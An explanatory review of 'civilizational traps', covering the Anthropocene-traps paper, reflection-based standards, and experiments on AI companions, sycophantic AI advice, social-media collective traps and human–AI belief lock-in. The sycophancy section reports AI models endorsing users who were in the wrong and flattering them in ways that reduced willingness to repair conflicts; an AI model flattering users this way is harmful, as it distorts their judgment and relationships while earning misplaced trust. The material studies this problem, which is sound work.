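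### Human wellbeing

Many people would say a civilization exists for the good of its people, so Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues replace fitness with wellbeing when they apply the idea of a trap to humanity. They include objective measures, such as access to sanitation and health care, as well as people's own reports of how content they are and whether they can fulfill their goals. Governments already collect much of this information, which makes wellbeing the most practical of the three standards.

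These measures can conflict. People may be healthier but less content, or content because they have never known anything better. A government that tried to raise a wellbeing score could raise it without improving anyone's life, an example of Goodhart's law. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give people who haven't been born.

It is unclear whether low fertility is a trap by this standard. A smaller population puts less pressure on land and climate, but leaves fewer workers to support each retired person. It also matters why families are small. People who want three children and can afford only one are suffering hardship, and changing their preferences would not help them. Low fertility isn't among the 14 "Anthropocene traps" that Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identify, and several of those traps involve too much growth.

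They chose the 14 traps through a series of exercises at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a Swedish research institute, between 2020 and 2022. They first asked staff which processes were driving humanity's present course, and 28 people suggested 61 processes. Four seminars then introduced the participants to evolutionary theory. Ten of the paper's authors proposed traps in writing, and participants in two half-day workshops, one with eight people and one with 14, combined and criticized the proposals.

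To qualify as a trap, something had to have begun as useful and had to be harming wellbeing globally, or be hypothesized to do so in future. It also had to involve a mechanism that, once operating, made the harm harder to escape. These criteria don't require two features of a biological trap, that a better option exists and that the harmful one is preferred. The list is therefore better read as a set of ways success can turn into harm.

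Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe four phases, which they illustrate with antibiotics:

1. **Initiation.** Researchers discover antibiotics, and the drugs work.
2. **Scaling.** Hospitals and farms come to depend on them. When one class of drug loses its effect, people move on to the next.
3. **Masking.** People take the drugs for granted while resistance spreads between countries, and poor monitoring hides the problem.
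4. **Trapping.** Some bacteria may come to resist every available drug, but health systems can no longer do without antibiotics. The practice is now in a state of **lock-in**, meaning that it has become very hard to change even though the evidence or people's interests have turned against it.

They also identify five mechanisms that can prevent escape from a trap. *Constraints* leave a system with too little variety to adapt, or tie its harmful features to useful ones. *Conflict* prevents countries or companies from agreeing to change course when each benefits from carrying on. A *tipping point* can make damage hard to reverse, because restoring an ecosystem may take a much bigger change than the one that damaged it. *Permanence* means that technologies tend to remain once invented, as nuclear weapons have. A *scale mismatch* separates a choice from its effects in space or time, so people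 don't see those effects, much as the frog never sees her pond dry up.

| Trap | What can go wrong | Mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Specialized systems, such as food production, can't absorb shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Growth for growth | Institutions pursue growth at the expense of wellbeing | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
| Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past tipping points | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
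| Division | Global cooperation fails and countries fight | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Contagion | Global connections spread diseases and other shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Infrastructure lock-in | Past spending keeps harmful infrastructure in use | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Chemical pollution | Long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
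| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| Technological autonomy | Automated systems no longer serve human needs | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| Misinformation | Digital media spread falsehoods and weaken democracies | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| Short-termism | Quick benefits win over lasting ones | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
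| Overconsumption | Buyers don't see the damage where goods are made | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Disconnection from the biosphere | City dwellers lose sight of the ecosystems they need | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| Loss of local social capital | Online life weakens local ties | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

The paper's main result is that 12 of the 14 traps could be in an advanced phase and ten are growing. Four of the 12 may have reached only the masking phase, so the researchers place eight firmly in the trapping phase. Three of the authors made the assessments, using data, published research and advice from their co-authors. Nobody outside the group checked the ratings, and the group had already selected these cases because they seemed to have a trapping mechanism. The researchers call their assessment a first step and invite others to scrutinize it.

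The ratings also depend heavily on the indicators used. For technological autonomy, the concern is that automated systems will come to act against human needs, but the trap was rated "growing" because investment in AI and robotics was rising and new kinds of both were appearing. These trends show the potential for harm rather than how much has occurred. The rating also dates from 2023, when the researchers wrote that many of AI's effects were still unknown.

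Growth for growth is the closest of the 14 to an animal's trap, because national income can serve as a cue. Governments pursue it partly because it used to improve people's lives. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues present data in which people in richer countries are more satisfied, but only up to a certain income. They say this could indicate a relatively mild trap, and they think damage from economic crises and environmental overshoot makes it worse. But the data only show that extra income has stopped helping much. To show a trap, one would have to find something else those countries could have done that would have left their people better off.

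The three authors also judged whether each trap makes each of the others worse, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible effects. They report 87 effects that aren't neutral, but the 83 they count as amplifying and the six they count as dampening add up to 89. The percentages don't settle which number is wrong, because the paper gives dampening effects as 5% of the 87, which would fit four effects, and as 3% of all 182, which would fit six. The error is too small to change the overall pattern, in which amplifying effects far outnumber dampening ones, but that pattern summarizes three people's opinions.

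### What people would endorse on reflection

Suppose everyone in a society is healthy, but they are content only because they have never noticed something terrible about the way they live. The society might still look successful by measures of persistence and wellbeing. Ord (2020) allows for this kind of failure in *The Precipice*. His existential catastrophes include an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is locked into a form with little or no value.

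According to the EA Forum's summary, Ord divides such dystopias by who wants them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, and only some people want an enforced one, such as the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most people in a **desired dystopia** want it. One of Ord's examples is a world that never recognizes some serious form of harm and so continues it forever.

Neither satisfaction surveys nor elections could reveal a desired dystopia, because its people want to live in it. Calling it a dystopia requires a standard that doesn't depend on what they currently want. One such standard is what they would endorse if they knew the relevant facts, understood the alternatives and had time to think. Its advantage is that people can be content and still be mistaken, but they are judged by their own values rather than an outsider's.

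But nobody can observe what people would think under those conditions, and different people might reach different conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that reflection would lead everyone to agree. If moral truth exists independently of what people think, it may be too strange to motivate them, and if it doesn't, people who start from different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific ones. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with bargaining, though they warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains.

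*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper by the same two researchers, Moorhouse and MacAskill, at the research organization Forethought, examines how easily a civilization could miss an excellent future. Their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), compares reaching such a future to an expedition to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, or if they can navigate well. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of possible futures would be excellent.

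One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so failing on one would lose most of the value even if the others went well. For example, if there are ten factors and a civilization scores 80% on each, it achieves only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the best possible result, even though it would look successful on any single factor.

The paper's opening illustration assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. This result depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and people who think that most comfortable futures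 are nearly as good as the best would put that figure much higher.

A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a comment on measuring value against the best possible future warns against imagining such futures as barren. Our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet most people would be delighted to live in it. If missing the best future counted as a trap, nearly every society would be in one.

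### Whether evolution discredits human values

Reflection might also undermine the values people reflect with. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines this problem because many AI safety proposals assume that AI should do what humans want. The paper illustrates the problem with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

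In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped our values and that it favors whatever helps organisms reproduce, regardless of what is morally true. The conclusion is that our values are unjustified. Some versions apply only to particular values, such as favoring our own species, while others apply to all of morality.

If the broadest version succeeded, nobody could choose suitable values for an AI. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't solve the problem, because that decision would also rest on an evolved judgment. Dale and Saad regard these sweeping arguments as arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up much of what one believes. But narrower arguments could still rule out some preferences as a guide for AI, or change how much weight those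 preferences deserve.

Reflection can still serve as a standard. Dale and Saad point out that if the goal is to satisfy the preferences people would have with full information, that information includes how those preferences evolved. Someone who learned that their distrust of strangers came from ancient rivalry between groups might abandon it, yet keep their love for their children without hesitation after learning that it evolved too. People have reason to examine a value that came from natural selection, but they still have to decide whether to keep it.

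The debunkers distrust values because natural selection shaped them. Hanson's argument about drift is the reverse, since he distrusts modern values because selection no longer shapes them. Someone who accepted both arguments would have no values left to trust, unless they noticed that Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture last and the debunkers judge them by whether they are true.

Dale and Saad also consider how an AI should respond if it encounters these arguments itself. They think it would be safer for the AI to change its values too little than too much, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They want mistakes in either direction to stay correctable, and compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most errors but not from adopting a goal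 that destroys their future.

The same caution makes sense for societies. If a civilization discarded an old value everywhere at once and the argument for doing so turned out to be wrong, no part of it would still hold that value. But caution also protects values that should be discarded.

### When competition is the problem

In all three kinds of failure, people may be choosing exactly what they would choose if they understood everything. They may be unable to act differently because others would then gain at their expense. The consumers in the models of evolutionary suicide destroyed themselves this way, and a civilization can also reach a dystopia that nobody wants in this way. Ord gives the example of market forces that create a race to the bottom.

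The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves, so they evolve much faster than biological organisms do. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules because it is efficient, until there may be nobody left who is conscious. In another, humor, love, games and art take more time and resources than they return, so minds that give them up and do nothing but work come to outnumber the rest.

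Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. They could happen without anyone wanting them, and a mind that valued art and refused to give it up would only end up with fewer copies than minds that gave it up. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be global coordination, possibly through a "singleton", a single agency at the top of the world order that could change which ways of life succeed.

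Bostrom's future would succeed by the standard of persistence, since it is full of complex, productive agents that reproduce quickly. It could fail completely by the other two standards. Hanson fears that people will keep what they enjoy but fail to reproduce, while Bostrom fears that reproduction will eliminate what people enjoy. Their remedies can also conflict. Hanson considers breaking the world into many insular cultures, though he thinks this would be costly and hard to enforce. It would restore variety, but it could also strengthen the kind of competition that worries Bostrom.

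The distinction matters for low fertility as well. If people have small families because they wrongly expect children to make them unhappy, better information could help. But if they stop at one child because a second would mean less money for tutoring and a worse chance against the neighbors' only child, they may understand the situation perfectly and need the neighbors to stop competing too. Even without rivalry, people could each be happy with their own choice and still regret the total number of births, because one couple's decision has almost no effect on the size of the next generation.

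Many real cases will combine the two. Buyers may prefer a harmful product because they can't see its effects, while the companies that sell it can't afford to withdraw it as long as their competitors keep selling it.

### A working test

Wellbeing is the most useful standard for most purposes because researchers can measure it. Persistence is better treated as a condition for other goals, and reflection as a check on cases where people seem content. But someone may reasonably choose differently, as long as they say so. To show that a society is in a trap, they should be able to do the following:

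1. **State the standard**, and say whose success it measures and over what period.
2. **Identify the cue**, and show that following it used to bring success by that standard.
3. **Name a better option**, and show that the present course does worse by the same standard.
4. **Explain why people stay.** If one person or country that understood the problem would do better by changing course alone, the main problem is a mistaken preference. If they would do worse unless others changed too, it is competition.
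5. **Show which exits are closing**, for example because skills, alternatives or the power to change institutions are disappearing.

A **dead-end trajectory** is a course that is bad by a stated standard and loses its exits as people follow it. If the course is bad but the exits stay open, a society may be in a trap that it can still leave. A society that is doing well while its alternatives disappear, like the checkerspots in 1990, isn't yet in a trap, but it has reason to worry.

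By this test, low fertility isn't a trap for humanity as a whole, even by the standard of persistence. The groups that still have large families are a retained alternative, and Hanson himself projects that they will eventually repopulate the world. Low fertility might be a trap for the culture that now dominates rich countries, if that culture kept shrinking and couldn't win enough converts to compensate. By the standard of wellbeing, someone would still have to show that people would live better with more children. By the standard of reflection, it would depend on whether people would still choose small families after seriously considering where that leads.

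## Experiments in which people prefer what does not benefit them

Researchers can give individuals different options at random, then measure both how much people want an option and what it does for them. They have recently done this with AI companions and AI advice, and they have used real money to measure how much people want social media. These experiments study individuals because nobody can rerun a society with different preferences to see whether its people would live better.

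With an AI companion, the misleading cue might be warmth. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* that AI can be well or poorly suited to people's evolved motives, including the motive to belong to a group. Their paper is theoretical, but warmth could plausibly mislead people. For most of human history, someone who listened patiently and confided in return was probably a friend who would also share food or help in an illness. A chatbot can listen patiently without providing that practical help.

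### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish **liking**, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from **wanting**, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as in some addictions. Someone can also like and want a thing that does them no good.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured all three in trials with 3,534 British adults. They varied how strongly an AI model acted as if it were seeking a relationship with the user.

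The model they used, Llama-3.1-70B, converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms these in a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and personal, the other cool and formal. From these they trained a **steering vector**, another list of numbers, which makes warm replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers and cool replies more likely when subtracted. If *h* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* for the steering vector, the adjusted model continues from

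*h* + *λv*.

The multiplier *λ* sets the strength of the steering. At 0 the model is unchanged, at +1 its replies are full of humor, expressions of emotion and claims about its own experiences, and at −1 they are cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar behavior, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

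In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five doses, from −1 to +1. About half talked about emotional and personal matters, and the others debated UK policy. About half of all participants had a version that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

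The table compares the warm versions (*λ* above 0) with the cold ones (*λ* below 0) in the four-week trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100. The last two rows use standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people typically differ.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, last conversation | +4 points |
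| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (no clear difference) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

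The warm versions lost most of their advantage in liking, partly because people tired of them and partly because people came to like the cold ones more. Wanting, however, increased. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions, even as people felt less and less understood. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about an ending.

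The researchers also measured whether participants would give up time for the AI. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation, though the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. Overall, the warm and cold versions of the AI did not differ reliably on this measure.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern was about four percentage points more common (one extra person in 23) with a warm version of the AI than with a cold one, so most of the people who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was about nine points (one in 11) between emotional conversations with a warm version and political conversations with a cold one.

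None of this improved people's emotional health, as measured by standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. The plausible range for the effect was −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so even a modest average benefit or harm is unlikely. Warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the emotional conversations had no effect, but again, this comparison was not randomized.

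### Why a moderate dose pulled hardest

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and fell at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. People enjoy a little humor and interest from a machine, but may recoil when it gushes or claims to have had a childhood. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers checked that the replies stayed coherent, so garbled text did not cause the drop.

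Unlike the imaginary birds that choose the densest shrubs, people in this trial didn't follow their cue to any extreme, which gives them some protection against crude exaggeration. But it won't protect them from a developer that adjusts its model to whatever users like best, because that process would settle near the dose that attracts users most. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

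By the working test for a trap, the trial shows a preference but not that it does harm. The warm and cold versions left people equally well off, so the preferred version was no worse for their wellbeing. It would be worse if it replaced something better, but ten minutes a day is unlikely to replace much. The participants also didn't choose their version, and the researchers paid them to keep coming back, so the trial lacks what Robertson and Hutto consider the best evidence of preference, a free choice between the options.

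### Trials that found benefits

Other trials have found that AI companions help. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. A comparison group rated their loneliness once a day without using the chatbot. In total, 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the comparison group finished the experiment. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot users' average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it.

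The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. The comparison group, which had no chatbot, averaged between 33 and 37 on the three days for which averages are given, so they were about as lonely as the chatbot users were before each conversation. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, and no faster among chatbot users.

The same paper describes an experiment with 1,381 people that helps explain the immediate effect. After one 15-minute conversation, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with an ordinary assistant built on the same model. It did not fall with a version that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversions. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which accounted for much of its advantage.

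AI companionship did worse when researchers measured loneliness over a longer period and compared AI with human company. *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam did reduce negative moods more than journaling did.

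These results are consistent with each other if a chatbot can comfort someone for an hour without changing how connected they feel in general. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students needed to give support as well as receive it.

The students' later choices count against a trap, because the most helpful activity, texting a person, was also the one they were most likely to continue after the study ended. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, offers a similar hint. Participants either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships,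 and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

All the participants in these studies were volunteers, and most probably had other people to talk to. The UBC researchers note that a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. For someone with nobody to text, a companion that cheers them up for an hour may be the best option available. That person's problem is hardship, and taking the chatbot away would make it worse.

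### Comfort that nobody went looking for

In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this often begins by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, mentions how upset they are, and gets a sympathetic reply. They learn that AI is good at this and always available, while friends may be asleep, busy or judgmental, so each good experience makes them more likely to turn to AI again.

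Shi and colleagues support the argument with a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start and end, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who discussed personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed only impersonal topics.

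The researchers told the personal-topic group what to talk about, so its members did not end up discussing personal matters by accident. The open-ended group is a better test of the argument, and its preferences moved in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues' trial is also consistent with the argument, since emotional conversations raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. But both studies recorded what people said they would prefer, and neither shows that participants went on to confide less in their friends.

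*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The cause is uncertain, because people whose friendships are already fading may turn to AI.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much an AI can remember between emotional conversations, because they think memory speeds up attachment. This proposal looks weak given Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which memory made little difference to most outcomes over four weeks. Shi and colleagues also suggest that assistants regularly encourage people to talk to a friend, which is aimed more directly at the problem.

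Of these findings, the shift in preference is the most relevant to whether a trap is becoming harder to leave. People who prefer AI for support still have their friends after a month, much as the checkerspots still had *Collinsia* in 1990. But friendships weaken when neglected, and someone who stopped confiding in friends for years might find it hard to start again.

### Advice that takes the user's side

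In Kirk and colleagues' study, making the model warmer also made it flatter users more. Its score on tests of flattery rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People may therefore be drawn to warm AI partly because it agrees with them, and there is better evidence that agreement can do harm.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in 11 AI models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts chosen were ones where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

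They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI that did one or the other. The table compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
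|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

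Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI 6–9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". People who were told the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Criticism may therefore account for some of the difference, by making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the imagined conflicts that would probably be an improvement, since the forum had judged the person to be at fault. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues write that they deliberately looked for ambiguous real conflicts. Nobody knew who was at fault in these, so someone who decided not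 to apologize after the conversation may have been right.

The experiments with imagined conflicts still come closer to a severe trap than the companion trials do. An impartial adviser's agreement is normally a good sign that a person has behaved well, and participants treated it as one. They preferred the adviser that made their judgment worse, even though a better adviser was possible. But no participant saw both advisers and chose between them. The harm was to people's stated intentions after a single exchange, and the experiments did not follow anyone long enough to see whether any friendships ended.

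### What developers gain from approval

Companies commonly improve AI models by collecting people's ratings of replies and making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If people rate flattering replies higher, this process will make the model more flattering without anyone deciding that it should be. Users also judge the advice at the end of a conversation, before they see what happens if they refuse to apologize.

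A company that tested only first conversations would measure an 11-point advantage in engagement for a warm, relationship-seeking model, nearly three times the advantage that remained after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings systematically overstate how much people will go on liking such a model.

Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, since training on approval weakens the link between approval and what is good for users. Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery, because it brings users back. They doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and recommend that regulators require tests for flattery before a model is released.

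Longer tests could change the incentive, at least for warmth. Users grew to like the cold models more, so a company that followed its users for months might find that extra warmth gains it little. These experiments measured the appeal of flattery only once, so they can't show whether people also tire of it.

### When everyone would rather leave together

A product can also leave its users worse off when none of them is mistaken about it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) define a **product market trap** as a situation in which someone uses a product because others do, but would be better off if nobody used it. They looked for such traps among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

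The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it at least matched the amount they had asked for. Students could therefore miss out on a deal they wanted by asking for too much, or end up with a bad one by asking for too little. On average, the 371 TikTok users wanted $55 and the 235 Instagram users wanted $47.

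Economists would usually conclude that these students benefit from the apps. But the researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app around.

To see how both answers can make sense, we can set the value of four weeks in which nobody on campus uses the app at zero. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to move from the present situation to that one, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting while everyone else stays would leave that user another $55 worse off, at −$79. For Instagram, the two values are −$6 and −$53.

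| Situation for the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including them | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except them | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student can choose only between the last two rows, and staying is clearly better. The first row is better still, but no student can bring it about alone. People who used an app they wished did not exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*, 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users gave this as their main reason.

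An agreement to leave together might not hold. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts if the other participants had already been asked to do so for pay. TikTok users still wanted $39 on average, and Instagram users $37. The average user would pay for everyone to leave, but would then be tempted to come back. The researchers suggest this may be because some people enjoy being among the few with access.

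Companies can also profit from deepening this kind of trap, because they can raise demand by making life worse for non-users as well as by improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X.

The evidence has important gaps. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. The campus-wide deactivation never happened, because the researchers could not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study thought there was about a 45% chance that it would happen. The method itself doesn't seem to produce negative values, since students put a large positive value on map apps when asked the same questions about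 them.

A shared four-week break also differs from a world without the product. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users preferred to live in a world without TikTok, well below the 60% who put a negative value on it in the payment experiment. Many TikTok users may therefore want a break from the app more than they want it gone. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% compared with 46%.

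If the valuations are right, many of these students are in a trap caused by competition, because even a student who understands the problem wouldn't benefit from being the only one to leave. This conclusion relies on the students' own judgment, expressed in dollars. The experiment did not measure their health or happiness, so it can't show whether they are right about what would be good for them.

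### What a few weeks can't reveal

Extending these trials could weaken the case for a trap as easily as strengthen it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the engagement gap between warm and cold models shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation. At that rate, it would disappear after about 11 more conversations, and people might then choose the cold version. But the sadness at parting might keep growing, and four weeks of data are compatible with either outcome.

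Even a longer trial would miss effects that come through other people. The AI trials gave different versions to different individuals while the society around them stayed the same. If most people confided in AI, a person who wanted to talk to a friend might find that friends had become less interested in listening or less practiced at it. A trial would not detect this change, because both groups would live among the same friends. The social media experiment shows that such effects can be large, since the value of leaving TikTok changed from a loss of $55 to a gain of $24 when others left too.

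The participants were also adults who had learned to make friends and settle arguments before these AI models existed. A month with a flattering AI adviser is unlikely to erase those skills, but children who grow up with one might never fully acquire them. Detecting such a loss would require decades of records on whom people turn to for help and how well those people can still give it.

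## How AI assistance could make a bad course hard to leave

A society can pursue something harmful for years and still recover if its members notice the harm, know another way to live and have the power to change course. AI could weaken all three conditions. People and AI systems might keep confirming each other's mistakes, so that nobody notices them. People might stop practicing what AI does for them and no longer know how to live without it. Governments and companies might stop needing people's work and then have less reason to listen to them. Researchers have tested how AI affects beliefs and skills, though mostly over months. The case that AI could weaken people's power consists of arguments and mathematical models.

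### Hearing your own opinion back

Suppose someone tells a friend that a restaurant is good. The friend repeats this to a colleague, who recommends the restaurant to the first person a month later. If the first person treats the recommendation as a second opinion, they have counted their own opinion twice.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI language models could lead a whole population into the same error. Developers train the models on what people write and which answers they prefer. People change their views after talking to the models, and developers then train the next models on those views. People and models thus learn from each other without correcting for the part that repeats what they supplied earlier.

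Their mathematical model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Every round works like this:

1. Each member takes a measurement, which is right on average but has some random error.
2. Each member averages their own measurements so far into a private estimate. Their confidence in it grows in proportion to the number of measurements.
3. The AI combines its private estimate with what all the people believed in the previous round. It multiplies each person's confidence by *λ*₁, its trust in people.
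4. Each person combines their private estimate with what the AI believed in the previous round, multiplying its confidence by *λ*₂, their trust in the AI.

A trust of 1 means treating the other side's belief as no less reliable than one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. Steps 3 and 4 produce the member's aggregate belief, which the other side learns from in the next round.

To see when this goes wrong, let *C* be the people's total confidence at some point. The AI adds *λ*₁*C* to its own confidence. Each of the *N* − 1 people then adds *λ*₂*λ*₁*C* to theirs. After two rounds, the same old evidence has therefore given the people a further

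(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂*C*

of confidence. If (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the one before, new measurements outweigh it, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The measurements soon count for almost nothing, and people become more and more certain of an estimate that is wrong.

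With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101. If each side trusts the other at 0.05, the factor is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so each echo is a quarter as strong as the last and the group does not lock in. At 0.2 the factor is 4, and the group locks in even though everyone discounts the other side's confidence by 80%. The threshold is a trust of 0.1, where the factor is 1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a factor of 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth, but with a factor of 1.1 they converged on a false value every time.

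The theorem appears to contain a misprint. In the printed version, the private estimates fail to reach the truth. But a private estimate is an average of unbiased measurements, so it always reaches the truth eventually. The proof in the appendix is about the aggregate belief, which must be the intended subject of the theorem.

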